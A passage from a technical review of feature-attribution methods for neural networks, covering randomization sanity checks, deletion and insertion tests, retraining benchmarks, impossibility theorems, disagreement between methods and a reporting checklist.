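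Negative numbers prevent this. If the share of 0.4 were −0.4, the results after three layers would be 0.10 and 0.35 from the first unit, and −0.46 and −0.01 from the second. The ordinary gradient contains negative weights, so gradient × input, integrated gradients and the epsilon rule for relevance propagation don't have the problem. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution have a related problem because they discard negative signals.

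DeepLIFT can track positive and negative contributions separately, as the RevealCancel rule does, but it still lets them influence each other. A negative contribution passed through a negative weight becomes positive in the layer below. Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction to test whether it explained how DeepLIFT retains information from the later layers. The altered DeepLIFT lost that information, as they had predicted.

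Another test compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a randomly chosen class. The SSIM between them was very close to 1 for the methods that lose the information, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. The *αβ rule*, which passes back both positive and negative contributions but gives the positive ones more weight, has the same problem at the commonly used weights of 2 and 1.

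Practitioners often combine rules, using the epsilon rule in the fully connected layers and the αβ rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, the resulting heatmap changes when the weights are randomized, but mostly because whole regions get brighter or darker, while the fine detail inside each region stays the same. On ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer, the combination doesn't solve the problem.

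Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the failure because most test photographs contain a single object. If the picture shows only a cat, a heatmap for "cat" and a heatmap for "dog" look equally reasonable. They add that the failure may do little harm in some applications. In brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, for example, simple local features may be enough to predict the disease, and the scan contains no evidence for another class.

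*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) defends these methods by interpreting their heatmaps as showing which information in the input the network used, not as scoring each pixel. A heatmap read this way could be useful, but it wouldn't be an attribution as this report uses the word.

### Problems with the randomization test

Guided backpropagation does badly on tests that randomize the weights but well on tests that remove pixels. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each photograph with blurred patches and recorded how far the output fell. Guided backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients. Blurring may have favored guided backpropagation,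 because it removes the edges and texture that the method tends to mark.

Binder and colleagues nevertheless fault the randomization test because noise gets the best possible result. SSIM depends on the covariance between two heatmaps, which is about zero for two independent noise images. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore look more sensitive to the weights than any real method. The gradient of a deep ReLU network resembles noise, so part of its good result may come from that resemblance.

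A second fault is that a network with random top layers still contains its trained lower layers. If those layers don't respond to a patch of plain grass, no layer above them can, so a faithful heatmap has to leave the grass blank both before and after randomization. Highly active regions also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues prove that if one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, random weights give the less active group the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time.

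Randomization can affect networks with skip connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, even less. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer near the top of ResNet-34, the new logits still correlated strongly with the original ones. The network still made similar predictions, so a completely different heatmap would have been wrong.

They conclude that the test can show whether the weights affect an explanation at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. They also mention two earlier objections. Sundararajan and Taly found that integrated gradients passes if the comparison keeps the signs, and other researchers found that some methods fail because of the chosen task, not because they ignore the weights.

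Hedström et al. (2023), in *Sanity Checks Revisited*, propose two repairs. The first averages over noisy samples, which reduces the advantage of speckled heatmaps. The second avoids comparing two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It randomizes the whole network and asks whether the explanation has become more complex. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the formula:

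score = (complexity with random weights − complexity with trained weights) / complexity with trained weights

If the complexity rises from 4 to 5, the score is 0.25. A positive score is good, because a network that has learned nothing shouldn't produce a simple, focused explanation. Random dots would be equally complex with trained or random weights and would score about zero, so noise no longer gets the best score. But a method could also score well just because random weights made its heatmaps messier, so a good score on the repaired test still doesn't show that the original heatmap was right.

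The choice of similarity measure still matters in recent work. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested the built-in heatmaps of a small medical vision transformer. After full randomization, their cosine similarity with the original heatmaps was 0.963, which would suggest a clear failure, but only 10.9% of the patches in the top tenth were the same as before, close to the 10% expected by chance. Smooth heatmaps without negative values always have a high cosine similarity, even if they highlight different places. For integrated gradients, the cosine similarity was 0.628.

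New methods can still fail randomization tests. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16 and found that the pixel rankings in heatmaps from SplitLRP, one of its own methods, barely changed (rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals).

### Deletion and insertion

Removal tests leave the network alone and change the image. The most common one, *deletion*, works like this:

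1. Rank the pixels by their attribution.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with the replacement value, such as black, and record the output.
3. Continue down the ranking until every pixel has been replaced.
4. Plot the output against the number of replaced pixels and measure the area under the curve.

A low area is good because it means the output fell quickly. *Insertion* starts with an image of only replacement values and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a high area is good.

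Both tests use only the ranking of the pixels, so two methods that rank the pixels in the same order get the same result, even if one satisfies completeness and the other's scores are a hundred times too large. The Sensitivity-n test of Ancona and colleagues does use the size of the scores.

The replacement value can decide which method wins, even in a linear model. Take S = 3x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, where S is 8. The gradient is 3 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so it ranks x₁ first. Gradient × input gives 3 and 5, so it ranks x₂ first. The table shows S after each step for two ways of "removing" a feature:

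| How a feature is removed | x₁ first (gradient) | x₂ first (gradient × input) |
|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | 5, then 0 | 3, then 0 |
| Add noise that averages −0.5 | 6.5, then 6 | 7.5, then 6 |

Tests that set features to zero favour gradient × input, because zeroing a feature removes its whole contribution, which is its weight times its value. Tests that add noise favour the gradient, because noise shifts every feature by the same average amount, so only a feature's weight determines how much the output changes.

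Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this. For any linear model, replacing features with zero makes the rankings from gradient × input, integrated gradients and occlusion the best possible, and replacing them with noise does the same for the gradient and SmoothGrad. They state the second result for noise between 0 and 1, but such noise raises the output when the weight is positive. For the output to fall, the noise has to be negative on average, as in the table. This correction doesn't change their main point that the best ranking depends on how the test removes a feature.

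In a linear model, changing xᵢ to rᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − rᵢ), which is exactly the score that integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give with r as the reference. The test therefore favours a method whose reference matches the replacement value, whether both are black or both are grey.

### Rankings that change with the replacement value

Real networks aren't linear, so Picard and colleagues also measured the effect directly. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 photographs, and computed the deletion scores with different replacement values. These included black, the mean colour, random noise, shuffled pixels, local averages and images that kept only part of the photograph's fine or coarse detail. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement value. Deletion rankings were equally unstable for a vision transformer.

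A researcher could therefore make any of many methods look best, even unintentionally, by choosing a suitable replacement value. MambaLIFT's lead over MambaLRP, for instance, depended on the replacement value.

Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion on the ResNet-50, with 11 replacement values and 14,000 explanations. Picard and colleagues traced this stability to out-of-distribution images, which weakens it as an argument for insertion. They measured how unusual each altered image was by comparing the network's internal activations with those for the nearest training image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images. Deletion got most of its score from a few early steps, when the image still resembled a real photograph.

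Insertion starts from an entirely artificial image, so it gives the best score to whichever method makes the image resemble the network's training data in the fewest steps. That may have little to do with why the network classified the original photograph as it did, so a stable ranking can still measure the wrong thing. The ranking was also less stable on the vision transformer.

A good replacement value removes the information in a pixel and keeps the image similar to those the network was trained on. None of the usual values did both, and those that removed more information also made the images more unusual. Most of the values weren't neutral either. When Picard and colleagues gave the network an image made only of replacement values, it usually still predicted a class with confidence.

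Filling the gap with a realistic background from a generative model doesn't solve this. Suppose a network tells huskies from wolves by the snow behind them. A faithful attribution ranks the snow first, so the test removes it, but the generative model fills the gap with new snow to match the rest of the scene. The network's output doesn't fall, so the correct attribution fails the test. If the test then removes the dog, the generative model may put snow there too, which adds to the evidence the network uses.

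Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that sets every activation in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. The image differs between networks because the input that carries no information for a network depends on what it has learned. Compared with the other values, this image gave a better compromise between removing information and staying familiar to the network. But the search may not find the best such image.

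Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score doesn't help much. Some researchers proposed this difference, called *symmetric relevance gain*, because it seemed less dependent on the replacement value. Picard and colleagues tested it with 10 replacement values and 12 attribution methods, and the ranking still changed. They think the earlier result looked stable because it left out the values that remove the most information. Several of the integration path comparisons described earlier use this kind of difference, so small leads in those tables deserve caution.

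### Retraining after removal

When the output falls in a deletion test, the cause could be the loss of important pixels or the altered image being unlike those the model was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, separate these causes by retraining. Their test, *ROAR* ("remove and retrain"), removes the highest-scoring pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on the result. Because the new classifier is trained on images with missing pixels, such images are no longer unusual inputs. If its accuracy still drops sharply, the missing pixels must have held information that the rest of the image lacks.

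Sixt and colleagues report that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did equally badly in this test, and worse than a random ranking. Removing the pixels these methods ranked highest reduced the new classifiers' accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Guided backpropagation largely ignores the top layers and integrated gradients doesn't, so their equal results show that ROAR doesn't detect the fault that the randomization test exposes.

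ROAR can also fail a correct attribution, because it measures what information the data contains rather than what the original network used. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the training data, and a network has learned to output x₁. The correct attribution gives all the credit to x₁. But if the test removes x₁ and trains a new network, that network can use x₂ instead and do just as well, so the correct attribution fails. This kind of redundancy is common in photographs, since neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information.

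The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a method removes exactly the pixels that show a bird, it leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the new classifier can learn to recognise that shape. A newer test called ROAD, which Eshghi and colleagues list among the measures for class activation maps, combines removal with a step meant to reduce such bias.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation because each method needs a new classifier for every fraction of pixels removed, so few papers include the full test on large networks. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) did use ROAR, and reports that its own method, which produces masks over the image, passed both that test and the randomization test.

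### Planted features

Researchers who make their own data can decide which feature reveals the answer. Shrikumar and colleagues did this with the motifs in their simulated DNA, and Sturmfels and colleagues with the corner that revealed the digit.

Planting a feature in the data doesn't guarantee that the network uses it as intended. The network may recognise only half of a motif, or pick up a side effect of the way the researchers inserted it. An attribution that highlights half a motif could then be right. Researchers can test this by changing only the feature and checking whether the output changes.

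Taimeskhanov and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by designing the network so that one region of the image could not affect its output, which meant that any heat there was certainly an error. This evidence is unusually firm, but it covers only one kind of mistake, because a heatmap with no heat in that region can still divide the credit wrongly among the others.

Planted features also tend to be easier to recognise than natural ones. Someone who has added a bright square to every photograph of a boat knows to look for bright squares. If a heatmap highlights the square, this shows that people can use the method to confirm a suspicion, but not that someone who had never heard of the square would notice the problem.

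### Outlines drawn by experts

For natural images, researchers usually use an outline of the object in place of a known answer. Zhou and colleagues and Selvaraju and colleagues both reported localization errors for class activation maps measured this way. In medicine, experts draw the outlines.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' outlines of disease. It also measured how well another group of human experts agreed with those outlines. Grad-CAM generally located disease better than the other methods, but all seven did significantly worse than the human experts. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind the experts on areas of disease that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from its coarse grid. It did better on images where the network was more confident.

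These results matter to a doctor who wants to use the heatmap to find the disease. They are much weaker evidence about faithfulness, because Draelos and Carin's objection to overlap applies here too. If a network has learned to detect a collapsed lung from the tube that doctors insert to treat it, a faithful heatmap highlights the tube and gets a low score, even though it is the heatmap the hospital most needs to see.

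Conversely, a method could get a high score without using the network at all, by highlighting whatever stands out in the picture. Objects in photographs are often large and near the centre, so even a fixed blob in the middle would overlap many of them.

Overlap is therefore informative only with separate evidence that the network uses the outlined area. For example, researchers could cover the diseased area in an X-ray and check that the prediction falls, then cover the rest and check that it doesn't. If both checks hold, a heatmap that points elsewhere is probably wrong. Covering part of an X-ray still raises the problem of choosing a replacement value, but one test on a large known region is easier to interpret than thousands of tests on single pixels.

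### A benchmark with several tests

Few papers apply more than one kind of test to many methods under the same conditions. *Playing the Network Backward* does so for gradient scores, class activation maps and relevance propagation, a close relative of DeepLIFT. It uses a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and two convolutional networks (VGG-16 and ResNet-50). The main test set has 565 ImageNet photographs with an exact outline of each object. To make the comparison fair, the paper first tested 2,021 combinations of settings on separate photographs and chose the best for each method.

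The table shows part of the results for ViT-B/16. "Inside the object" is the share of the attribution within the object's outline, and "Peak on object" is how often the highest score falls there. "Removal" is the area under the curve of the model's output as the first 20% of pixels are changed, starting with the highest-scoring. "Instability" is how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly. Except for the αβ rule, each row uses the settings that gave the best overlap with the outlines.

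| Method | Inside the object (higher is better) | Peak on object (higher is better) | Removal (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| Relevance propagation (gamma rule) | 0.644 | 0.873 | 6.64 | 0.300 |
| Relevance propagation for transformers (AttnLRP) | 0.644 | 0.855 | **6.43** | 0.456 |
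| SHAP, estimated from altered inputs | 0.565 | **0.961** | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| αβ rule | 0.509 | 0.724 | 6.97 | **0.166** |
| The paper's own method, tuned for overlap | **0.711** | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

A different method scores best in each column. The paper's own method is a modified αβ rule with a setting that controls how widely the credit spreads. Narrow settings concentrate the credit on a few patches that match the outline, which raises the overlap but worsens the removal result. Using the benchmark to choose settings for removal instead improved that result from 7.48 to 6.78, still behind AttnLRP. Broader settings lowered the overlap to 0.461, but the heatmaps also showed parts of the surroundings that the network had used.

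SHAP's high score in the second column comes partly from how the test counts hits. This version of SHAP gives a single score to each patch of the image, so many pixels share the highest score, and the test counts a hit if any of them touches the object. When the benchmark instead used one random pixel from the highest-scoring patch, SHAP lost its lead.

On the two convolutional networks, relevance propagation again did best in the removal test. Class activation maps and methods that alter the input were best at placing their highest scores on the object. The paper's own method had the most attribution inside the outline. Its lead was clear on VGG-16 (0.685 against 0.613 for the epsilon rule) but narrow on ResNet-50 (0.719 against 0.711 for the gamma rule).

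The αβ rule shows that stability alone does not make a method good. Its heatmaps changed least when the image changed slightly, which many researchers count in a method's favour, but they also changed least when the benchmark randomized the network. After every layer of ViT-B/16 had lost its trained weights, the rank correlation with the original heatmaps was still 0.454, the highest of all the methods. Sixt and colleagues had found that this rule, among others, loses information from the later layers, which would help explain why its heatmaps depend so little on the network.

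The benchmark also tracked how credit moved through the network. It treated the backward pass as a collection of weighted paths from the output to the input and measured how much these paths differed between the trained and the randomized network. The paths diverged as soon as the first layer was randomized and soon differed about as much as those in two unrelated networks, while the heatmaps kept part of their original pattern. Adding up all the paths that reach each pixel had therefore hidden much of the change in the backward calculation.

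## What may be concluded from an attribution

An attribution can describe a network correctly and still not answer the reader's question. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would improve the model's decision, and a doctor whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. People often infer such answers from the sign or size of a score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some popular methods these inferences can be no better than guessing.

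### A theorem about complete and linear methods

The theorem applies to complete and linear methods, such as integrated gradients. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score, which must be the output at the input minus the output at the reference. Here are four functions with a reference of 0 and an input of x = 2:

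| Function | Score at x = 2 | Slope at x = 2 | Change in output if x rises to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3x − 4ReLU(x − 1) | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 2x − 2ReLU(x − 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| x − 2ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |

The first two functions have equal scores, but raising x raises one output and lowers the other, so a positive score doesn't show that increasing the feature would increase the output. The last row shows that a feature with a score of zero can still affect the output. Adding any function of a second feature leaves the scores for x unchanged, because the method is linear.

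Any other score is possible too. Suppose the output is 4 − x from x = 1 upwards and has a constant slope s between 0 and 1. The output at 0 is then 3 − s, so the score at x = 2 is 2 − (3 − s) = s − 1. We can choose s to give any score without changing the function near x = 2.

Bilodeau and colleagues' general result needs these premises:

- The method is complete and linear.
- The question concerns a range of values around the input, and the reference (or some of the references, if there are several) lies outside that range.
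- The possible models include functions with either of the behaviours in question near the input and straight pieces further away. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.
- The user relies on the attribution alone and wants a rule that works for every possible model.

Any such rule must treat two models with the same score alike. If it returns "rising" 70% of the time for a score of 2, it is right 70% of the time for the first function and 30% for the second. The two guaranteed success rates therefore can't add up to more than 100%, a total that guessing without the attribution also achieves.

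This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that half of all conclusions about trained networks are wrong. But errors can be common even in simple models. For example, suppose the model is ax² − x, with the coefficient a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with references of −0.8 and 0.8, the score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. They have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time.

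Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions could show if raising or lowering a feature would give the higher output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

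The poor result on the first question may be partly due to how the scores were interpreted in the experiment, where a higher score counted as evidence that raising the feature raises the output. For y = x at x = −1, with a reference of 0, integrated gradients gives a score of −1 even though raising x raises y. Dividing the score by the feature's difference from the reference would fix this example, but the theorem would still apply because it covers every way of interpreting the score.

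The theorem covers integrated gradients and the common version of SHAP that fills in missing features while ignoring their correlations. It doesn't cover the gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they aren't complete. DeepLIFT's scores depend on how a network is built, so a theorem about functions doesn't apply to it directly, but the Rescale rule gives the same scores as in the table if the networks are built as written. Grad-CAM scores grid cells and isn't complete in general, so the theorem doesn't cover it either. Grad-CAM can still be unreliable, since it can highlight regions that have no effect on the output.

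The theorem limits what users can infer from attribution methods that have two particular properties. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly, as showing that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. If the applicant wants to know how an extra $5,000 of income would change the model's prediction, running the model once with the higher income will show it.

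Broader questions take more runs. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any pixel. The question is whether raising these pixels by up to 5% can ever raise the output by 1%. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs with random values would detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, without false alarms. Their formula underestimates the number of runs if the effect appears only when all ten pixels are near the 5% limit. The same guarantee then takes about 22 million runs, compared with 11 for a single pixel.

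Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to changes in a feature within a small enough range, but how small depends on the model. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, study what else the user has to know. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that the original prediction left open.

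If the model could be any differentiable function, the gradient is uninformative, because the function can bend immediately beyond the input. The gradient becomes informative when there are limits on it and on how fast it changes. For example, if the slope for a feature is 1 and can change by at most 2 per unit, raising the feature by 0.1 must raise the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. SHAP values are likewise uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth but informative for shallow ones. An attribution is therefore more useful when it comes with evidence about how smooth or simple the model is.

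### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. They mostly cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. All but one thought the sizes of the scores weren't comparable between methods.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four give the share of top features that two explanations have in common, counting either all shared features or only those that also match in rank, in sign or in both. The other two compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features, one by rank correlation and the other by the share of feature pairs in the same order. They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (which estimates SHAP values from altered inputs), the gradient, gradient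 × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. They didn't include DeepLIFT or Grad-CAM.

| Data | What the comparison found |
|---|---|
| COMPAS: 7 features of criminal defendants | With a neural network, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some defendants |
| German Credit: 20 features of loan applicants | Disagreement was generally stronger than on COMPAS |
| AG News: news articles | Most pairs of methods gave fewer than 10% of the top 11 words the same rank |
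| Photographs, with a network trained on ImageNet | Rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP over image regions, but 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad over pixels |

Another 25 people compared pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions. When they thought two explanations disagreed, they often chose KernelSHAP (66.7%) and rarely gradient × input (7.0%). The most common reasons were that one method had a better theory or a newer paper (33%) and that one explanation matched their intuition (32%). Intuition is a poor guide here because one purpose of an explanation is to reveal when a model relies on something absurd, like the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier.

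Fourteen of the participants had seen such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, five didn't know how to resolve them, and only two suggested measuring faithfulness.

Some of the disagreement doesn't need resolving. On COMPAS, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed closely with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The pairs measure different things, so both can be right, as in the earlier example of two investments.

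Other disagreements come from error, such as too few integration steps or too few samples. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the scores settled, so this probably explains little of their result. Sarpong and Commey suggest these checks:

1. Confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features.
2. Compare their references and what each method treats as a missing feature.
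3. Run each method again with more steps or samples to measure its error.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the first three checks don't explain the difference.

Attributions can also differ because the models differ. *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that read electrocardiograms, reports an average correlation of only 0.52 between the attribution maps of networks trained on the same data from different random starting points. The paper cites implementation invariance as a reason to expect similar maps, but that axiom applies only to networks that compute the same function. Two equally accurate networks may rely on different parts of the recording, in which case their maps should differ.

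*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for features that carry much of the same information. Equally good models can rank such features differently, so no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable across all of them. Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this result concerns rankings across several models.

Agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove that they are correct. For the function 3x − 4ReLU(x − 1) at x = 2, every complete method gives x a score of 2, so users could compare several methods and still wrongly conclude that raising x raises the output. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training, and agreement produced this way is weak evidence that the explanations are right.

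### Changing the attribution but not the prediction

Researchers have designed tiny changes to images that alter a heatmap substantially while barely affecting the prediction. Sarpong and Commey list saliency maps, gradient × input and Grad-CAM among the methods affected. These changes work because the gradient jumps where a ReLU switches on or off, as in the earlier thresholding example. For 3x − 4ReLU(x − 1), moving x from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the output only from 2.97 to 2.99, but the slope from 3 to −1.

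Nielsen and colleagues argue that an attribution shouldn't change much if a small change to the input leaves the decision the same. This is a sensible requirement for an explanation that people will act on. But both slopes in the example are correct, so an unstable attribution may still be faithful to a model whose local behaviour changes abruptly.

An attacker can also alter the model. In the earlier construction, changing s gives any desired score at x = 2 without affecting the output nearby. Sarpong and Commey describe a similar attack on LIME and KernelSHAP, which test a model on artificial inputs. A model can discriminate against real applicants but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs, so its explanations look fair.

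An attribution is therefore weak evidence of fairness if the company that supplies it has something to hide. These attacks don't show that ordinary training produces such models, or that attributions for an unaltered model are false. An auditor who can run the model can test it more directly by changing the protected attribute in real applications and seeing whether the decisions change. This test can still miss discrimination through related features, such as an address.

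### Contribution to an output and causes in the world

A feature can contribute to a prediction without causing the target or even being related to it. In an example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026), the target Y and a feature X₂ are independent, and a second feature is X₁ = Y − X₂. The best model is X₁ + X₂, which uses X₂ to recover Y exactly.

If Y = 1 and X₂ = 3, then X₁ = −2. With a reference of (0, 0), gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all give X₁ a score of −2 and X₂ a score of 3. X₂ has the larger score, although X₂ alone cannot help predict Y. The model uses it only to remove an unwanted part of X₁. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor*. For instance, a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure normally rises with age, a model may still use age to judge whether a reading is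 unusually high.

Editing X₂ by 1 in the model's input changes the output by 1. Changing X₂ in the world would also change X₁, and their effects on the output would cancel. Neither change would affect Y. Similarly, treating a symptom may lower a model's estimate of disease risk without affecting the disease.

Deletion tests don't reveal the problem, because removing X₂ does make the predictions worse. Haufe and colleagues consider this a flaw in both the tests and the attribution methods. They propose that a feature should get a significant score only if it is statistically associated with the target. That property would be useful for scientific discovery, but it is different from faithfulness. The score of 3 correctly describes the model but shouldn't be treated as a fact about the disease.

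The distinction also matters when checking a model for discrimination. A high score for sex in a hiring model may mean that the model favours one sex, or that it uses sex to correct another feature that differs between men and women. Telling these apart requires knowing how the data arose. Claims about causes also need an experiment, such as the laboratory changes to DNA described earlier, or a well-supported causal model.

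### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The table applies it to two results from earlier sections. The first is the Grad-CAM heatmaps for the network that Selvaraju and colleagues trained to distinguish doctors from nurses, and the second is the DeepLIFT scores that Shrikumar and colleagues used to turn one handwritten digit into another.

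| What to report | Grad-CAM: "nurse" | DeepLIFT: 8 rather than 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | VGG-16, trained on 250 pictures of each profession; logit for "nurse" | Convolutional network with 99.2% accuracy; score for 8 minus score for 3 |
| 2. Features and display | 14 by 14 grid cells, enlarged; negative values set to zero | Single pixels, with signs |
| 3. Reference | Zero activations, implicit | All-black image |
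| 4. Meaning of absence | No filter in the layer responds | The pixel is black |
| 5. Path or sampling | None; one gradient, averaged over each feature map | None; direct comparison using RevealCancel |
| 6. Axioms | Neither completeness nor implementation invariance | Completeness, but not implementation invariance |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | No random sampling | No random sampling |
| 8. Sanity check | Heatmaps changed in a test on Inception v3, but little by one measure | Heatmaps changed in a test on VGG-16 |
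| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Indirect: balancing the training pictures raised accuracy from 82% to 90% | Erasing pixels moved the output further towards the target than with other backward-pass methods |
| 10. Known failures | Averaging can hide evidence or put it in the wrong place; the grid is coarse | Black pixels score zero; scores depend on how the network is built |

Both sanity checks were run on other networks, so a full report would include the same checks on the network being explained. The checklist also includes a measure of stability, such as how much the scores change when the input changes slightly.

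Together with the retraining result, the Grad-CAM heatmaps support the claim that the network relied partly on faces and hairstyles, but they don't show how much a particular hairstyle affected the prediction. The DeepLIFT result identifies strokes that favour 8 over 3 compared with a black image. It can't show where to add a stroke to turn a 3 into an 8, because the pixels there are black and score zero.

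The checklist is only a proposal, and complete reporting doesn't make an attribution correct. The checklist also has no separate item for the conclusion the reader is supposed to draw. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is a good reason to add one, because a score that is sound evidence for one claim can be useless for another.
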